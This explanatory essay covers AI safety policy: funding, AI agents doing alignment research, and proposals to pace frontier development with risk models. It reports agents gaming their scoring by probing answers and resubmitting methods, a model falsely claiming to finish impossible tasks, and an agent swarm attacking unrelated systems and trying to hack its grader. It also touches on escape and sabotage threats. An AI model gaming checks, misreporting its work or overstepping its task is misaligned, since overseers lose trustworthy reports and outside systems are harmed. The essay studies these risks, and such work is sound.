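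### Calls for a Manhattan Project

Others wanted a government programme. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", in which the American government would bring the leading companies together and build secure data centres for dangerous experiments. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, asked the government to fund a "crash project" of research, mainly on nearer threats such as disinformation and fraud.

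A common objection is that researchers do not agree on the goal. The physicists of 1942 disagreed about how to make bomb material, but they all knew what it was for and how they would test the result. AI safety researchers disagree about whether to aim for AI that shares human values, AI that obeys its users, or AI that people can contain even if it does neither. Byrd acknowledges that "we can't even define what alignment would mean", but concludes that work should start as soon as possible.

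Disagreement about the goal is a good reason not to put all the work into one large programme with one director, but a weaker reason not to spend more, since a government could fund several approaches at once. Some parts of the problem already have clear goals. One is protecting model weights from foreign spies, which a crash programme could probably speed up.

Public funding for alignment research has been far smaller than funding for the wartime programmes. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. In July that year the British government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, and had raised this to £27 million by February 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion in October 2025 for medical research and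 protection against the risks of AI, but set no schedule and no fixed split between the two.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related work in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). That is about 5,000 times Open Philanthropy's offer, though the comparison exaggerates the gap because AI companies also employ safety researchers. Forethought doubts that the AI safety field could use tens of billions of dollars well at short notice, since it would first have to start new projects and train people. AI systems that did the research would remove much of that delay.

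### AI systems as safety researchers

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he took part in an experiment close to Superalignment's original plan. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave AI agents a problem that Leike's old team had studied in 2023: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This imitates the future problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score is

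(student's result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result)

The best possible result is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the best possible result is 80%, a student that gets 65% right scores 0.25.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude then spent up to five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents did better when the researchers gave each a different, loosely described direction to explore, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

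This success was limited, since the scores came from small models judging which of two chat answers people would prefer. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on a full-sized Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents also cheated. An agent could learn the correct answer to a test question by changing one answer, submitting everything again and seeing whether the score rose. Other agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

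In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems, ten known faults in language models that included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any result, and then trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program measured how much of the gap to a perfect safety score the method had closed, and rejected methods that made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

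The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task) of the gap. They also reduced every fault on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people choose what to measure, let agents search for methods, and then refine the results.

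In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released, after full safety training, had closed 72%. If a weaker model can do this for a stronger one, developers could in principle repeat the process with each generation. But the test covered only the ten faults and did not check whether the improvement would survive further training.

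The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts that the researchers examined, and none of those attempts supplied a winning method. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better because the agents are good at reducing faults that people already know how to measure.

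Open-ended research is harder for the agents. In another 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, but the failure is consistent with the agents' dependence on a clear score.

### Does AI speed up research?

Anthropic wants to automate alignment research so that it can keep pace "as AI begins to build itself". How much AI already speeds up research in general is less clear, and the leading companies' accounts differ.

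According to figures Wiblin cites, by mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and each employee was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude's share had passed 90% and that engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The company also estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

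Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its research as a whole. ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) summarises the evidence, which included a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's working code, but about 88% of changes still needed human involvement. The company's index of model quality had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace could be due to chance.

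In late November, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's recent progress partly to AI systems helping to build their successors. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he gave no details and also credited investments made six or seven months earlier.

The two companies' reports conflict less than they seem to. At both companies AI writes most of the code, but an engineer who produces 45 times as much code doesn't make 45 times as many discoveries. Researchers also need computer chips to run experiments, and automating their work doesn't supply more chips. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's models improved unusually fast when Claude Mythos appeared, then returned to roughly their earlier pace of improvement over the next two months, even though staff were using Mythos in their research. He thinks the jump probably came from the model's size,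 but two months is too short to settle the question.

Faster research would not necessarily help safety, because it could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 12 years away, safety research needs 8 years, and putting the results into practice takes another 2, because builders have to secure data centres and governments have to pass laws. The table shows what happens if AI makes all research four times as fast but does not speed up construction or lawmaking.

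| | Present pace | All research four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research finishes | year 8 | year 2 |
| Results are in practice | year 10 | year 4 |
| Dangerous AI arrives | year 12 | year 3 |
| Outcome | 2 years early | 1 year late |

If safety research and the rest of AI research speed up equally, two spare years become a delay of one year. Safety research would have to speed up more to avoid this, but it may well speed up less. Companies can measure within hours whether a model has become better at programming, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so experiments on it take longer. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

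### Checking the work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could lead people to release a dangerous system even if the AIs doing the research are honest. They say its final product would be an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be pursuing hidden goals. Nobody can safely test that estimate by giving the system power and waiting to see what happens, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or signs inside the model, and judge how much it shows.

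People are often bad at such judgements. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory corrected them. In most sciences, such mistakes are tolerable because later evidence exposes them. With a very powerful AI system, the correction might come only after a disaster.

Using AI systems as researchers could make the problem worse. If developers train them on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Current models don't always report failure honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task 29% of the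 time.

More studies would not necessarily make the conclusion safer. Suppose each of five studies has a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if half of each study's risk comes from an assumption that all five share, they all miss it in at least 5% of cases. Copies of one AI model have the same training and are likely to share many assumptions, so extra studies by them may add little protection, just as backup encryption adds little if it shares a weakness with the original.

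Human checking also limits the time that automation can save. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, the whole project can't become more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train AI on research that people can check, and hope it does equally well on research they can't. Or they could divide a difficult judgement into smaller parts that people can check, though nobody has a good method for combining the parts when their errors are related. Both are unsolved research problems. People can't safely leave them to automated researchers, because they need the answers before they can trust those researchers' work. They therefore need to start this work early, even if AI eventually does most safety research.

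## Slowing AI development to give safety work time

If people can't finish safety work sooner, they can try to delay the danger by deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, which supporters call pacing. Each year of delay moves the start-by date for safety work a year later. Suppose again that AI makes all research four times as fast, so that dangerous AI arrives in year 3 and safety measures are in use in year 4. Delaying dangerous AI by one year would close the gap, but only if safety work carried on at full speed.

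In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, but they did not. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed another letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed their own limits.

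### The proposals of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, had already called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *How to pace the US frontier* came out a week after the employees' letter and lists four rules that the US government could impose.

| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later, and human researchers still find improvements |
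| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak |
| Only older models for AI research | Models must have finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Each company may run at most a 1% existential risk per month | Assessors have to put a number on a risk that nobody can measure |

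The group would start with the pause because it is simplest, and move towards the risk limit, which it thinks would work best if assessors were competent. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators can't easily tell it from research that makes models more capable. A company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety research if its competitors can read the results.

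The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the total risk is about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30 months. American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project calls its limit "enormously high" but thinks even that limit might be extremely hard to meet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. But in September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them to improve alignment. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm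 of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, then agreements among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete stop but called for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, the waits would add up to about a year over four to six generations. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment.

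On the same day, 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work.

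Such limits require a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. OpenAI puts the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the models that brought major advances in mathematics and hacking. If these are natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives the correct next piece has risen from 37% to more than 45%.

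Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its score, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would therefore hardly have slowed OpenAI during those years. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers train and test their models on different data. Pachocki acknowledges this too, but believes more openness would help developers find a way to do it, according to Mint's *Explained*. He set no initial limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

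### How much time would be enough?

The delay needed depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan therefore asks how productive the research would have to be. Gan imagines a government that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay no AI milestone by more than 12 months, since a longer delay might let a foreign rival take the lead.

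The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. At any moment the hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe threatens, is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves each time *S* rises by about 0.69.

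The calculation then has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492, or roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe per month. The hazard is therefore about 57 times too high, and safety knowledge has to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. If a company spends all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17.2 months.
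3. Development may last at most 30 months, made up of the normal 18 and the permitted delay of 12.
4. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 times, as productive as assumed.

If the research is only half as productive as assumed, the reduction takes more than 34 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because a company that spends all its computing power on safety never builds the final model.

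Under Gan's solution, "learn-then-replay", the company stops improving its models for the first 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. The policy works as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, and at that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

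The drawback is that customers get nothing for 30 months. If the government is sure that productivity is at least as high as assumed, 7.5 months of learning is enough, and customers keep part of the computing power afterwards. They then lose about half the value of AI services over two years, but only 4.1% over five. The risk is again 8%.

All these numbers are based on judgments. The AI Futures Project suggested, "for the sake of example", that a risk limit might reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect, which implies that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. He also assumed that twenty times as much computing power makes the research 2.7 times as fast. The figure of 2.9 months per halving follows from these two assumptions. The experiments with automated safety researchers don't provide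 a better figure, because they measured known faults in existing models rather than the chance of losing control of a stronger one.

Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher thinks the danger is much smaller, at 5% to 10%. His required productivity stays the same at those levels, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. With the original ceiling, fewer halvings would be enough.

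Safety research can also get more computing power without slowing AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes taking it from customers, mostly early on, while leaving every milestone on its original date. In the main example, this reduces the risk from 75% to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of services. Slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point for the same loss to customers. However, if customers would receive less than about 64% of the computing power once development was complete, slowing research would allow additional safety work with a smaller loss to them.

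### When a pause helps most

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can help with safety research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper that considers only people alive today. Without much better medicine, all of them will die, so a long delay is bad for them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

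Gan tested this with a 12-month pause in which companies move their computing power from capability research to safety research, then continue at the original pace. Without a pause, the risk is 75% in every row of the table.

| Assumption about safety research | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout, and findings stay useful | 0 | 15% | 15% |
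| Three times as productive by the end | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early knowledge becomes obsolete | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Both changes | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings also lose much of their value, and even then it lowers the risk by only three percentage points. Waiting too long is much worse, because three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months of development. A pause that starts after about month 17 increases the total risk, because people spend another year with a model that is already dangerous, and little development remains that could be made safer by what is learned during the pause.

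A late pause also cannot undo earlier exposure. At full speed, the hazard passes Gan's ceiling in month 13, so a pause in month 15 begins two months after the government has broken its promise. With a ceiling about three times as high and both changes from the table, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the promise, so a government would have to recognise and use a window of about ten weeks. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge.

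Bostrom's plan is most convincing if nearly all the danger comes from deployment. If a model can escape or sabotage research while a company is training it or using it internally, reaching the capability quickly is itself dangerous.

### Rivals, lost benefits and wasted time

A country that slows down may lose its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. Racing is also risky, because American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, and China might steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it.

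These are reasonable arguments for using up to a year of delay, but not for more. They also depend on a rough estimate of how long China would need to catch up. If it would need only six months, development could last 24 months instead of 30, and Gan's minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to about 0.72. A longer delay would need an agreement with China.

Delay also postpones the benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths among people alive today, on average, as a 0.75% chance that everyone dies. In the AI Futures Project's example, about a year of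 delay lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 35 percentage points, so the delay is clearly worthwhile if takeover would kill most people. For someone who puts the total risk at 1%, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it removed at least three quarters of that risk.

The think tank IFP suggests that governments decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and shift resources away from them only if a threshold is crossed. A slowdown would not stop people from using AI, because existing models could serve more customers in the meantime.

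The extra time may also achieve nothing. In Gan's model, if safety research has no effect, the rule on minimum shares of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the rule on older models raises it by 16.8, because both prolong the period in which people live with dangerous models. Amodei, by contrast, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of the dozens it has already moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Research on today's models will probably help with their near successors, but is much less certain to help with superintelligence.

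Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so development may be faster afterwards. The AI Futures Project fears that AI could advance very quickly if an international agreement collapsed. In Gan's model, faster progress can reduce the risk because people spend less time with each dangerous AI system. But he assumes that moving to a stronger one is equally dangerous at any speed, which is doubtful if people need time to notice problems.

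### Preparing to slow down

Slowing AI development has a lead time too. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a simple pause today with almost no preparation, but more precise rules need auditors with access to company systems and experience in telling AI research from other work. The group therefore recommends trying these rules out early. A government could first reserve 5% of computing power for published safety research, a share small enough that it would not matter if companies misused all of it. It could then raise the share to 25% once the rule worked.

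An international agreement to slow AI development would require each country to check that the other was not secretly training new models, even though a government could tamper with its own data centres. These checks would need hardware such as devices that monitor traffic between chips. The AI Futures Project warns that without such hardware, countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips to reassure each other. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of an inspection system.

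Suppose a government wants to be able to slow AI from the start of 2029. It needs one year to pass a law, one to choose auditors and agree on their access, and three to develop and install the monitoring hardware. If it does these one after another, it has to start by the beginning of 2024. If it does them all at once, it has to start by the beginning of 2026. AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for when AI will automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. They all think aggressive pacing should begin by then, but they disagree about whether it should begin immediately.

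The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to agree on standards voluntarily before a law exists, because "passing laws can take time". He also says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law similarly held back American rubber companies in 1940.

Voluntary measures are also hard to check. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, or will see when training begins. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October securities filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access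 similar to that of its employees, and they could in principle confirm such a delay.

Preparation may be worthwhile even if nobody orders a slowdown. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports some preparation despite the uncertainty, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Auditors and incident reports would also be useful if development continued at full speed, but hardware for verifying a treaty would be largely wasted if no treaty were agreed.
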